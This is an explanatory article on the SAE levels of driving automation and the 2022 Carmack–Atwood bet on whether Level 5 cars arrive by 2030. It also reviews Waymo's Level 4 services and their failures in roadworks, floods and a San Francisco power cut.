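# Level 5 self-driving cars: what they require, when they were predicted, and the bets made on them

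## The six levels of driving automation and what Level 5 requires

A Level 5 car would drive itself in any place and weather a human driver could reasonably manage, without needing anyone ready to take over. No such car exists yet. The term comes from SAE J3016, a standard that sorts driving systems into six levels, from 0 (a human does all the driving) to 5. Engineers, lawmakers and journalists rely on the scale, and it has also been used in bets. In March 2022, the programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood bet $10,000 on whether Level 5 would arrive by 1 January 2030.

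Driverless cars, on the other hand, are already in business. In September 2026, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was offering passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area rewards for combining its rides with public transit, as Walford reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicles News* (2026). *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation* (Božović, 2026) classifies these taxis as Level 4. They drive themselves only within limits that Waymo has set, whereas a Level 5 car would have no such limits.

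### How the scale works

SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued J3016 in January 2014. SAE took most of the scale from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added Level 5 for a car that could go everywhere, a category the German scale lacked. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dates from 20 September 2026 and replaces the April 2021 edition. SAE has rewritten the one-line description of each level in plainer words. Level 5, formerly "Full Driving Automation", is now "automated driving under all conditions in which humans can drive", with no human driving needed. SAE warns that these descriptions are not the definitions. The more detailed wording below comes from the 2021 edition, which was in force when Carmack and Atwood made their bet.

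SAE's levels describe how a human and a machine divide the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, braking, accelerating, noticing and reacting to what is on the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Choosing the destination and departure time is not part of this work. The level depends on who does which part and on where the system works.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and reacts | Who takes over after a failure | Where the system works |
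|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | Human does one, system the other | Human | Human | Within limits |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | Within limits |
| 3 | System | System | Human | Within limits |
| 4 | System | System | System | Within limits |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever and whenever a human driver reasonably could |

Ordinary cruise control is Level 0 because it holds a speed without reacting to other traffic. Automatic emergency braking is also Level 0 because it acts only for a moment. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead, is Level 1 as long as the human steers. If the system steers as well, it is Level 2. A Level 2 system may handle the wheel and pedals for an hour at a stretch, but it can recognise only some of what happens on the road, so the human has to watch for the rest. *Driving Automation Definitions*,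 a plain-language guide to J3016, gives a short rule for telling who the driver is: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

At Level 3, the system does all the driving while it is on. The person behind the wheel may look away, but has to respond when the system signals for a takeover. SAE illustrates the difference between being reachable and keeping watch with a fire alarm, which people notice when it goes off even if they weren't monitoring it. After the signal, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person must also react to some failures that trigger no signal, such as a burst tyre that drags the car to one side.

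A Level 4 system needs no such person, because it handles its own failures. When it cannot or should not continue the trip, it brings the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. Depending on the fault and the surroundings, that can mean pulling onto the shoulder with the hazard lights on, driving back to a depot or stopping in the lane. In SAE's example, a motorway system nears the end of the motorway while the person in the driver's seat is asleep. The system sounds an alert and, if the person does not wake, parks the car safely. Some Level 3 systems can also reach a minimal risk condition when there is an empty shoulder alongside, but they remain Level 3 because a Level 4 system must be able to do so whenever the need arises.

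The limits in the last column of the table define a system's *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the manufacturer designed it to work, including places, road types, speeds, weather, light and times of day. The domain can be very small, as in SAE's example of a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, because almost nothing unexpected can happen there.

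### The line between Level 4 and Level 5

The table's entries for Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the last column. A Level 5 system drives as independently as a Level 4 one and handles breakdowns the same way, but it has no operational design domain. Under the 2021 definition, it can drive on public roads anywhere in its region of the world, in all road conditions in which a "typically skilled human driver" could reasonably drive an ordinary car. Its design does not restrict it by weather, time of day or geography.

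SAE judges "anywhere" by what a human driver can manage, so it makes exceptions for conditions such as white-out snowstorms, flooded roads and glare ice. A Level 5 car that meets one of these may pull over and wait for it to pass. But a system that is not designed for ordinary heavy rain, which most people can drive through without much trouble, has a weather limit and belongs at Level 4.

SAE also allows Level 5 cars to have limits unrelated to their ability. A car that can drive on every road in the United States can still be Level 5 if legal or business reasons keep it from crossing into Canada or Mexico. This is sensible, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a car is Level 5. SAE notes in a footnote that manufacturers may also set an operational design domain for commercial reasons, such as expected revenue. A boundary on a service map therefore does not show whether the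 software would fail beyond it or the company just does not expect to make money there. Level 5 depends on what the car could do beyond that boundary, and usually only the manufacturer has the data to judge that.

SAE has a practical reason for keeping the two levels apart. A driverless city taxi is useful within the city to a blind person or anyone else who cannot drive, but only a Level 5 car could take them everywhere other people drive. SAE therefore rejects the phrase "fully automated" for a taxi fleet confined to a city centre.

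### Help from a distance

A car with nobody inside may still rely on a person elsewhere, and the 2021 edition introduced terms for the two ways this can happen. In *remote assistance*, a distant person gives the car information or advice while the system keeps driving. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops because an object in its lane seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and clears the car to proceed. In another, a car is stuck at unannounced roadworks, and the assistant draws a path around them. In *remote driving*, the distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. SAE does not count this as automation, because a human is driving.

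In *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an SAE International interview, the chair of the J3016 committee explained that a driverless car stays at Level 4 if it relies on remote assistance, but is Level 3 if it relies on a remote driver to take over. The level depends on whether the system or a person handles a failure. A Level 4 delivery vehicle that breaks down and parks itself stays at Level 4 even if someone then drives it back to the yard by radio link, because the system has already brought it to a safe stop.

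It is less clear how much remote advice a Level 5 car could accept. SAE's 2021 table of human roles includes a remote assistant at both Level 4 and Level 5, so using one does not rule out Level 5. But SAE defines remote assistance as help with a situation that the system cannot manage, and a Level 5 system ought to manage whatever a human driver could. A car that needed advice at every set of roadworks would fit the definition badly. Remote assistance is also becoming a distinct occupation. In August 2026 an industry group published guidance on training and assessing remote assistants, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026).

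### Design, safety and steering wheels

A level describes what a manufacturer designed a system to do. According to SAE International's 2021 text, no test or set of tests can conclusively establish a system's level, so the manufacturer assigns it, usually from its own knowledge of the design. A system designed for Level 5 therefore remains Level 5 even if it encounters one road it cannot handle. A Level 4 system in a test car remains Level 4 even while a safety driver sits at the wheel, ready to take control. A person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 system is still classified as the one who is ready to take over.

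A high level does not prove that a system drives safely. A Level 5 system could drive everywhere yet crash more often than a Level 2 system with an attentive driver. SAE International's 2026 edition includes a note that it is not a safety standard; regulators write those separately. China published the final text of its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems in September 2026, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). The first global technical regulation on automated driving received formal approval in June 2026, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026).

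You can't tell a car's level from the controls in its cabin either. A manufacturer can leave out the steering wheel and pedals but confine the car to a few streets, which makes it Level 4. Since 2021 the definitions have also allowed a driverless Level 3 vehicle, in which case the person who takes over sits in a remote control room. A Level 5 car could still have a steering wheel for owners who enjoy driving.

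### Four systems, classified

A driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes but requires the driver to watch the road is Level 2. It would still be Level 2 if it completed whole journeys across a city without a correction, because its design relies on the driver to notice what it misses. Tesla's supervised system is an example.

A motorway system that drives in traffic jams and hands back control when the road clears is probably Level 3. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2026) covers products of this type under the name "motorway chauffeur systems". Japan proposed the standard, according to *New International Standards for Motorway Chauffeur System* (2026), a notice from its industry ministry, METI. Handing back control is not enough to classify a system as Level 3, because a Level 4 motorway system also alerts the person in the driver's seat when the motorway ends.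 The system is Level 3 if its design relies on that person to respond, and Level 4 if it can always reach a minimal risk condition alone.

A robotaxi that serves one city without a driver, with remote assistants on call, is Level 4. Expanding the service to fifty cities would enlarge its operational design domain, but the robotaxi would still be Level 4.

The last car, which is hypothetical, is Level 5. It drives wherever a competent person would. Its owner can send it from Chicago to a cabin in the Rockies in January, at night, over roads its manufacturer never tested. It still counts as Level 5 even though it pulls over and waits when a blizzard is too heavy for any sensible driver to continue, and does not cross into Canada because its manufacturer has no permit there.

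### Objections to the scale

The most common complaint about the levels is that people read them as a progression, or even as a schedule in which the industry finishes Level 3, moves on to Level 4 and eventually reaches Level 5. SAE rejects this reading in its 2021 text, which describes the levels as names for categories, with no order of merit, sophistication or deployment, and rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. But numbering the categories from 0 to 5 encourages people to read them as a progression, and marketers have long used the term "Level 2+".

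The level numbers are also a misleading guide to difficulty. SAE acknowledges that "for simplicity" it uses one set of numbers to cover both how the human and the system divide the work and the conditions in which the system operates. As a result, an airport shuttle on a fenced track ranks above a Level 3 car that can handle open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather, even though SAE considers the car harder to engineer. For the same reason, Level 4 covers very different systems, from a campus shuttle to a taxi that can handle all but a handful of a country's roads and is very nearly Level 5.

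Another objection is that the definition of Level 2 does not require manufacturers to check that the driver is watching the road. Level 2 covers both basic motorway aids, which keep the car in the middle of its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, and systems that can handle city junctions. Drivers tend to pay less attention as such systems perform better.

In 2023, Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, proposed classifying systems by what the human has to do. Its categories are eyes-on/hands-on, eyes-on/hands-off, eyes-off/hands-off and no driver. Buyers can understand these without a manual, and the categories divide the broad Level 2 by whether drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. They are less useful for Level 5, because "no driver" covers both a Level 4 taxi restricted to Phoenix and a Level 5 car, and that distinction matters most for a forecast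 or a bet.

The scale's defenders stress its value as a shared vocabulary. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report that SAE published for the standard's tenth anniversary, credits it with giving engineers common terms early on and with later expanding to recognise the human roles in automated driving. In the 2021 interview, the committee chair compared it to a constitution. The 2026 edition partly addresses the critics' objections by including the need for "continual driver supervision" in its new one-line description of Level 2. Lawmakers have also found the categories precise enough to use, and the Chinese safety standard defines its scope by naming Levels 3 and 4. Level 5 is harder to use in this way. Its definition is clear enough about what such a car would have to do, but it provides no test and names nobody to decide whether a particular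 car qualifies, so people who disagreed would first have to settle whose judgement to accept.

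## The 2022 bet between John Carmack and Jeff Atwood

On 4 March 2022, John Carmack tweeted that he had bet Jeff Atwood $10,000 that Level 5 self-driving cars would be commercially available in major cities by 1 January 2030. Atwood (2022), who bet that they would not be, set out the terms the same day in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, a post on his blog, Coding Horror. They did not choose a judge for the bet.

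Carmack is best known for programming the video games Doom and Quake, and he later ran a small rocket company. When he made the bet, he was consulting chief technology officer at the virtual-reality company Oculus, according to Freethink's *Oculus exec bets $10,000 we'll have fully autonomous cars by 2030*. Atwood co-founded Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and Discourse, which makes forum software. Neither man was known for work on cars. Carmack suggested the bet as a fun way to get publicity for science and engineering, and Atwood, who calls Carmack one of his biggest heroes, accepted.

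### The terms

The bet is at even odds, and the loser gives $10,000 to a charity of the winner's choice. The charity must be tax-exempt in the United States under section 501(c)(3). In 2030 the two men may adjust the sum for inflation if both agree.

For Carmack to win, "completely autonomous self-driving cars meeting SAE J3016 level 5" must be "commercially available for passenger use in major cities" by the deadline, either for sale or for hire. A major city is any of the ten most populous in the United States. Atwood explained that a "completely autonomous" car performs all driving tasks under all conditions, except in natural disasters or emergencies. Once a passenger gets in and selects a destination, the journey must require "zero human attention or interaction".

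Readers questioned this wording in the comments below the post, and replies that appear to be Atwood's clarified several points. One city from the list is enough, even though the terms use the plural. People must be able to pay for the service in some form. Remote help from a person counts as human intervention. The car must handle all weather except emergencies, such as hurricanes, when nobody should be driving.

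These replies came after the two men announced the bet, and neither Carmack's tweet nor Atwood's post contains them, so how far they bind Carmack is debatable. He has no reason to dispute the one-city rule, which makes his side easier to win. But SAE's 2021 text leaves room for a remote assistant at Level 5, so a car could meet the standard Carmack named in his tweet and still fail the rule on remote help. He could then fairly object that he had bet on the standard alone.

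### Why each man took his side

Atwood made the bet because he thinks everyone is "underestimating how difficult fully autonomous driving really is". He did not say which part of driving would hold the engineers up. He wanted self-driving cars, so his prediction was not wishful thinking. He would much rather read, watch videos or talk to his family in a car than drive it, and he asked readers to prove him wrong, promising champagne if they did so by 2030. His scepticism is about Level 5 and the date, since in another reply that appears to be his, he had no doubt that driverless trucks would run on highways within our lifetimes.

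Atwood returned to the subject on Twitter in October 2022, quoting a line about Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had built an early driverless Prius. For most of the years since, Levandowski had felt that he and his competitors were "90% of the way to full-blown robot cars". The quotation fits Atwood's case well, because a project can seem nearly finished for a decade if the last tenth contains most of the difficulty. But it describes one engineer's past optimism and gives no estimate of how long the last tenth will take.

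Carmack gave no reasons in his tweet. He came closest to giving some in August 2022, in a five-hour interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. By then he had decided to work seriously on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could learn whatever a person can learn. He expected engineers to get a long way without it by turning more and more human tasks into narrow problems with a measurable goal and training a separate system on each. He called self-driving cars one of the "questionable cases". Driving has a *long tail*, a very large number of situations that are each rare but together frequent enough to matter for safety. Carmack thought it plausible that handling the long tail would require AGI, but said this was "not my bet".

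He weighed this against the argument that "data solves almost everything". If a company recorded enough driving, any new situation would fall between situations its system had already learned from, and the system could interpolate a response. Carmack said Tesla might be able to collect that much data from the cars it had already sold, "but maybe not".

That is much more hesitant than a $10,000 bet makes him sound. His side also depends heavily on the argument from data, as his forecast for AGI shows. He put the chance of "signs of life" of AGI by 2030 at perhaps 55 or 60 per cent, and his example was a system that could learn and interact about as well as a toddler with a learning disability. He did not expect a sudden leap from there to something far more capable. A system with a toddler's abilities could not be trusted to drive, so if Level 5 does require AGI, it would probably arrive too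 late for Carmack to win, even on his own timetable, which he considered optimistic.

### The link with vision-only driving

The terms of the bet do not mention sensors, although people often connect it with *vision-only* driving, in which a car perceives its surroundings with cameras and uses neither radar nor *lidar*, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A Level 5 car would win the bet for Carmack whether it used lidar or only cameras. His remark about Tesla in the August 2022 interview was about how much data its cars could collect and did not mention cameras or lidar.

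Tesla's bet on vision-only driving is a business strategy, with no opposing bettor or deadline. *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, a 2021 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reported on a software update that stopped using radar and relied on cameras alone. Tesla had announced in May that year that it would remove radar altogether from Model 3 and Model Y cars built in the United States. Waymo and Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car company, combined cameras with radar and lidar, and drove only on streets they had already mapped with laser scans. *Seeing Like a Sedan*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, describes Tesla's choice as a bet that, if successful, will let it build its Cybercab for a fraction of the price of a Waymo.

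Carmack's bet could succeed while Tesla's bet on doing without lidar failed, or the reverse. If Waymo sold rides in a Level 5 car with lidar in Houston in 2029, Carmack would win, but the result would not support Tesla's decision. If Tesla ran camera-only taxis with nobody at the wheel in all ten cities, but confined them to fixed service areas because they could not drive themselves elsewhere, Atwood would win, even though cameras would have proved good enough for a large Level 4 business.

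### Where the wording leaves room for dispute

Level 5 has no geographic limit, so it is odd that the bet names cities. One explanation is that the cities are where customers must be able to get the car, which could then drive them elsewhere. Ride-hailing companies also started in a few big cities, and passengers had to get in there but could ride out of town. Similarly, a customer in Chicago might hire a Level 5 car, ride to Springfield, Illinois, and use it there all weekend, even though nobody in Springfield could order one.

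The terms favour the first explanation over the alternative, which is that the cities are where the car must be able to drive. Under that alternative, a taxi that could handle every street in Phoenix would be enough, but it would be Level 4, and both men named Level 5. The wording also ties cities to the cars' commercial availability rather than to where they can drive.

The list of cities is also imprecise. Atwood did not say which year's population figures to use, and a city near tenth place in 2022 may have dropped out of the top ten by 2030. The replies refer to metropolitan areas, which would produce a different list. Washington, for example, is one of the ten largest metropolitan areas in the country but is far outside the top ten by city population. These differences would rarely matter for a true Level 5 car, since a company that could sell it everywhere would be unlikely to avoid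 all the biggest markets.

"All conditions" is harder to pin down. Atwood presented his explanation as SAE's definition, but the two differ. SAE requires the car to drive only where a skilled human driver could, so it doesn't have to handle glare ice. Atwood made exceptions only for natural disasters and emergencies, and ice on an ordinary January morning is neither. Taken literally, his wording requires more than Level 5. But "emergency" can also be read broadly enough to require less. Some American cities declare a "snow emergency" mainly to get parked cars out of the way of the ploughs, while many people are still driving. It probably makes sense to use SAE's benchmark for weather, since Atwood cited SAE as his source.

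His phrase "zero human attention or interaction" comes directly after a sentence about the passenger, but the reply on remote intervention extends the rule to people elsewhere. The reply does not distinguish remote assistance from remote driving or set an allowable rate of intervention. The rule might therefore exclude a service that everyone else called Level 5, even if its cars needed human advice on only one trip in a million.

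The commercial condition is comparatively easy to meet because it sets no minimum number of cars and no maximum price. A dozen cars at $500 a ride would satisfy it, but a free trial for the company's employees would not. Private sales and taxi rides should count equally, since both make the cars available to paying customers.

J3016 leaves it to the manufacturer to decide whether a car is labeled Level 5, so a boastful company could apply the label to a car that can't drive in the rain, and a cautious one could withhold it from a car that can drive everywhere. The bet's terms require cars "meeting" Level 5 but leave open whether the manufacturer's label is necessary or sufficient. They also don't specify an edition of the standard, though the 2021 edition, in force at the time, is the natural one to use.

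Others have tried to make Level 5 easier to judge by describing a journey. One example is *Will Level 5 self driving cars be available by (YEAR)?*, a question on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events. Its creator wanted to ride from an obscure road missing from Google Maps to another country without monitoring the car, over bridges and on ferries, through roadworks and any weather a human could drive in. Places that had outlawed self-driving would not count against the car. The creator also promised not to bet on the question, to stay objective, whereas Carmack and Atwood have no neutral judge.

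Even carefully drafted terms can't cover every situation. Manifold's *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025) concerned only one company and one summer, but its creators didn't foresee that safety monitors might ride in the passenger seat. They called this "a big monkey wrench" and had to add a rule for it, knowing that people on each side thought the answer was obvious. The Carmack–Atwood bet runs for almost eight years, which leaves far more time for unforeseen developments.

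### Four hypothetical services

The table applies two readings of the terms to four imaginary services, all of which charge passengers and open before the deadline. On the strict reading, the car must meet SAE's definition of Level 5 and drive without any human help, including remote help. On the lenient reading, the car only has to be able to drive throughout one listed city, only the passenger's attention matters, and heavy snow counts as an emergency.

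| Hypothetical service | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| A taxi that covers all of Phoenix and uses remote assistance | Atwood wins | Carmack wins |
| A privately sold car that drives on any road but stops in heavy snow that most local drivers get through | Atwood wins | Carmack wins |
| A taxi without a steering wheel that serves one part of Los Angeles | Atwood wins | Atwood wins |
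| A service sold only in Chicago, whose cars drive on any road and in any weather without remote help | Carmack wins | Carmack wins |

The Phoenix taxi is most likely to cause a real dispute, because Waymo's existing taxis are Level 4 and could develop into something like it. To a passenger in Phoenix, it would feel like the car Carmack predicted, since they would only have to get in and choose a destination. But it could not take them to the Grand Canyon. Atwood has the better argument here, because Carmack could win only if "level 5" were taken loosely to mean "very good".

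Whether the private car counts as Level 5 depends on how heavy the snow is. If careful drivers would stay at home, SAE would allow a Level 5 car to stop too, and Carmack could win even on the strict reading. The example in the table involves snow that people do drive in, so the car is only Level 4. Carmack's best reply would be that Atwood wrote "emergencies" without defining the word, and that a city's official declaration is as good a definition as any.

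The Los Angeles taxi would not win the bet for Carmack on either reading, even though it has no steering wheel. The two men cannot have meant an even more lenient reading, which would accept a driverless taxi that serves any part of a listed metropolitan area. Waymo was already letting the public book driverless cars in suburbs of Phoenix in March 2022, so on that reading Carmack would have won on the day he made the bet.

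The Chicago service is a win for Carmack unless Atwood insists on the plural in "major cities", and the reply about one city being enough should rule out that objection. The win might be hard to verify, though. If the company opened in November 2029, the bettors would have seen the car in only a few weeks of winter before the deadline. They would have to decide whether to trust the company's account of what the car could do in February, or in the mountains.

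### How the bet might end

The most detailed assessment in the discussion of *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* is a ChatGPT "deep research" summary dated 1 June 2025, which rated Atwood the more likely winner. A note with the summary called that date the midpoint of the bet, but the midpoint fell around 1 February 2026. The summary said Carmack's chances might improve if fully driverless services were spreading to more cities and handling bad weather by 2027. It said Atwood's scepticism would look justified if robotaxis still worked only in the Sun Belt, the warm southern states, with safety drivers on standby.

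The summary is a chatbot's forecast, and neither bettor has to accept it. The signs of progress it lists also track Level 4 better than Level 5. Handling snow and heavy rain is relevant to the bet, but the number of cities served is much weaker evidence, because a company can map each new city and test there without ever building a car that can drive in places the company hasn't prepared for.

As of December 2026, a little over three years remain. If the deadline passes and no company has offered anything it calls Level 5, Carmack could win only under the lenient reading, and he may concede. The bet would be harder to settle if a company announced a Level 5 car in 2029. Carmack and Atwood could accept the company's word, ask an engineer they both trust, or test the car on a difficult trip of their choosing, perhaps from Chicago to a farm in Wisconsin in the snow. Failing a drive that most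 people could manage would be strong evidence that the car was not Level 5, though completing one trip would not prove that it was.

Atwood's post provides for none of this. Its only arrangement for 2030 is the inflation adjustment, which both men must agree on, and they presumably expected to settle everything else by agreement too. A friendly settlement is likely, since the money goes to charity either way and Atwood would be glad to lose. But for the same reasons, Atwood could concede because of an impressive Level 4 taxi, and the result would then not be proof of Level 5.

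## Driving on any road, in any weather, without remote help

On an ordinary trip inside the service area, riding in a Waymo taxi feels much as it would in a Level 5 car, because the passenger can pick a destination and ignore the road until the car stops. The differences appear in unusual conditions. In November 2026, Waymo stopped all passenger trips on motorways after three of its cars drove into roadworks. A week later it paused its whole San Francisco service because several cars had got stuck on flooded streets.

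### Where the public can ride

Waymo was operating in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026 and listed another 15 as "up next" (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). News outlets counted 13 to 15 cities that autumn, probably because they group neighbouring cities differently. The fleet had nearly 4,000 cars in August (Small, 2026, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*).

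Waymo said in February that it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week across six metropolitan areas. By September it was giving about 357,000 a week in California alone, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The national total has presumably grown well past February's.

The service areas are small compared with the country. The German blog post *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's estimates of their size. Phoenix had the largest, at more than 350 square miles, followed by the San Francisco Bay Area with more than 330. Houston and Dallas had about 50 each. The twelve largest fleets covered roughly 1,500 square miles between them. In October Waymo announced nearly 250 more, spread over five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5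 cities*). With that addition, the total is about one two-thousandth of the land area of the United States. The share of Americans who live there is much larger, but a Level 5 car would have to drive in the rest of the country too.

Six of the nine most populous US cities have driverless rides: Los Angeles, Houston, Phoenix, San Antonio, San Diego and Dallas. Anyone in Houston has been able to hail a car since 20 August (Waymo, 2026), and anyone in San Antonio or San Diego since 14 October (*From the road*, 2026). The other three, New York, Chicago and Philadelphia, are not among Waymo's 15 cities. San Jose, which Waymo's Bay Area service reaches, ranked tenth in the 2020 census, but some later estimates put Jacksonville tenth, and Waymo does not operate there.

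Paid driverless rides therefore already exist in a major city, as the Carmack–Atwood bet requires. For Carmack to win, a Level 5 car must provide them, and none does. The Houston service covers only 50 square miles, less than a tenth of the city.

Three other operators work within similar limits, choosing their cities and preparing for each one. Baidu, which runs China's best-known robotaxi service, Apollo Go, reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Zoox, owned by Amazon, began offering free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025, using a vehicle with no steering wheel. The Star reported in August 2026 that Pony AI, a Chinese company expanding abroad, would deploy 2,000 robotaxis in Europe with Uber.

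### How a service opens in a new city

Waymo starts in a new city by mapping its streets. In August 2026 it was preparing to map its first German city and to test there with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). The maps are much more detailed than a phone's navigation app and record the positions of lanes, kerbs, crossings, stop signs and traffic lights. The car compares the map with what its sensors detect to help work out exactly where it is. The map also shows where to look for a traffic light before the light comes into view.

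The later steps can be quick. In San Diego, Waymo opened its service to everyone 14 weeks after announcing that it would take the human supervisors out of its cars, though it had done the mapping and supervised driving before then. Holt (2026) reported the announcement on 8 July 2026 in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*. By mid-August, California's regulator had approved passenger service in San Diego, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*. At the start of September, Waymo began admitting people from a waiting list. Tens of thousands had signed up in San Diego, Denver and Tampa, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Six weeks later, anyone in San Diego could ride.

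| Step | What happens | Would a Level 5 car need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Staff record the streets in detail | No. It could use a map, but would also have to drive without one |
| Supervised driving | The system drives while a trained specialist sits at the wheel | Not in each city. The manufacturer would still test the design before launch |
| Driverless trials | The specialist leaves the car, and employees usually ride first | Not in each city |
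| Permission | Regulators approve the service where the law requires it | Yes, where the law requires it |
| Invited riders | The company admits people from a waiting list | Only for business reasons, such as too few cars |
| Open service | Anyone with the app can book | This could be the first step |

A licensed driver can drive in an unfamiliar city without any of this preparation, and a Level 5 car must be able to do the same. SAE's definition does not forbid maps, and a manufacturer might well map every road in the country. But roads change, and after a crew repaints a junction, the car must rely on its sensors rather than the outdated map.

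The amount of local work each new city needs is a better sign of progress towards Level 5 than the number of cities. If Waymo could open its fiftieth city after two weeks of checks, its software could probably handle unfamiliar streets by itself. But speed alone can mislead, because a richer company can also open cities faster by hiring more people to map and test them.

### Motorways and roadworks

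Even before November, Waymo offered motorway rides in only five of its operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Aguilar Prieto (2026) counted 13 areas in total in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, so eight had no motorway rides.

A self-driving car that can't handle a situation is much more dangerous on a motorway than on a city street, although motorways can look easier to automate because they have no pedestrians or junctions with traffic lights. A car that stops in its lane on a city street mostly annoys people, but the same stop at 65 miles per hour can cause a serious crash, and there may be no shoulder to pull onto.

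On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a section of US Route 101 that a construction crew had closed near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car appeared to try to get round a traffic break by the California Highway Patrol. In a traffic break, officers drive slowly across the lanes with their lights flashing to hold back the traffic behind them, often so that someone can clear the road ahead. Most drivers understand that they should stay behind the patrol car, even if they have never seen a traffic break before.

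California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways on 11 November. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said they had repeatedly driven into construction zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

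Waymo cars had also driven into active construction zones on 18 May. The DMV then imposed restrictions, and corrective measures followed, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. In June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to stop them driving into motorway roadworks. The November halt to motorway rides was the state's second that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The November failure is more worrying than the one in May because it came after a repair intended to prevent it. Crews lay out cones, barriers and signs differently at each site, so a fix that works for one layout may not work for another.

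A legal ban does not by itself rule out Level 5, since SAE lets a Level 5 car stay off roads for legal reasons. But California's DMV based its ban on how the cars drove, and Waymo also suspended paid motorway rides in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where the ban does not apply. It kept testing on motorways with specialists at the wheel. Waymo seems to have narrowed its operational design domain because its system was not ready for motorways.

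### Snow, ice and floodwater

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) stated that its system could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. Waymo was still developing the ability to drive in snow. Cold weather alone poses little difficulty for the software, but snow affects almost every part of driving. It hides lane markings and kerbs, and the banks left by ploughs narrow the road. Flakes and slush can also cover the sensors. The tyres grip less, so the car needs more room to stop and has to steer more gently.

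Experts interviewed for *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) said that snow makes the objects it covers hard to detect. A snow-covered parked car, for example, has a different outline from a clean one, and a system trained mostly in Phoenix and Los Angeles will have encountered few snow-covered cars. The experts thought Waymo could overcome these problems with more time and training data.

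Denver will provide some of the first public evidence. It is the only one of Waymo's 15 cities where substantial snow is a normal part of winter. By early December, Waymo had been carrying the public there for only about three months, and its Denver fleet was still in the dozens in September. Waymo and Tesla are also bringing their robotaxis to the Detroit area, where snow and ice will probably be one of the industry's toughest tests, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026). If Waymo pauses service on snowy days while other taxis keep working, its cars will have a weather limit that Level 5 does not allow. A pause during a blizzard that keeps everyone at home would not show whether they have such a limit.

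Flooding raises the same question about what a reasonable driver would do. On 18 November 2026, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars caused traffic jams during a storm because they could not get through flooded streets. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reported that the water was up to three feet deep in places and covered two lanes of Oak Street beside Golden Gate Park's Panhandle.

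SAE does not expect a Level 5 car to drive through three feet of water. A person would normally see a flooded street from a distance, turn round and try another road, and a Level 5 car would have to do the same or wait somewhere out of the way. Stopping in traffic is worse than either. Waymo was probably sensible to pause service across the whole city with cars already stuck, but the pause shows that it did not trust the fleet to find its way around the water.

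### The San Francisco power cut

The best-documented failure came on 20 December 2025, after a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had already programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to go, as California also requires of human drivers.

Waymo says its cars handled more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But at some junctions a car would ask a remote assistant for what Waymo calls a "confirmation check" before going ahead. This precaution causes little trouble on an ordinary day, but so many cars were meeting dark signals at once that their requests overwhelmed Waymo's ability to answer them, as the trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported. Cars waiting for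 an answer held up the traffic behind them.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. The authority may have counted some cars more than once, since Bloomberg put the whole Bay Area fleet at a little over 1,200 cars nine months later. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand.

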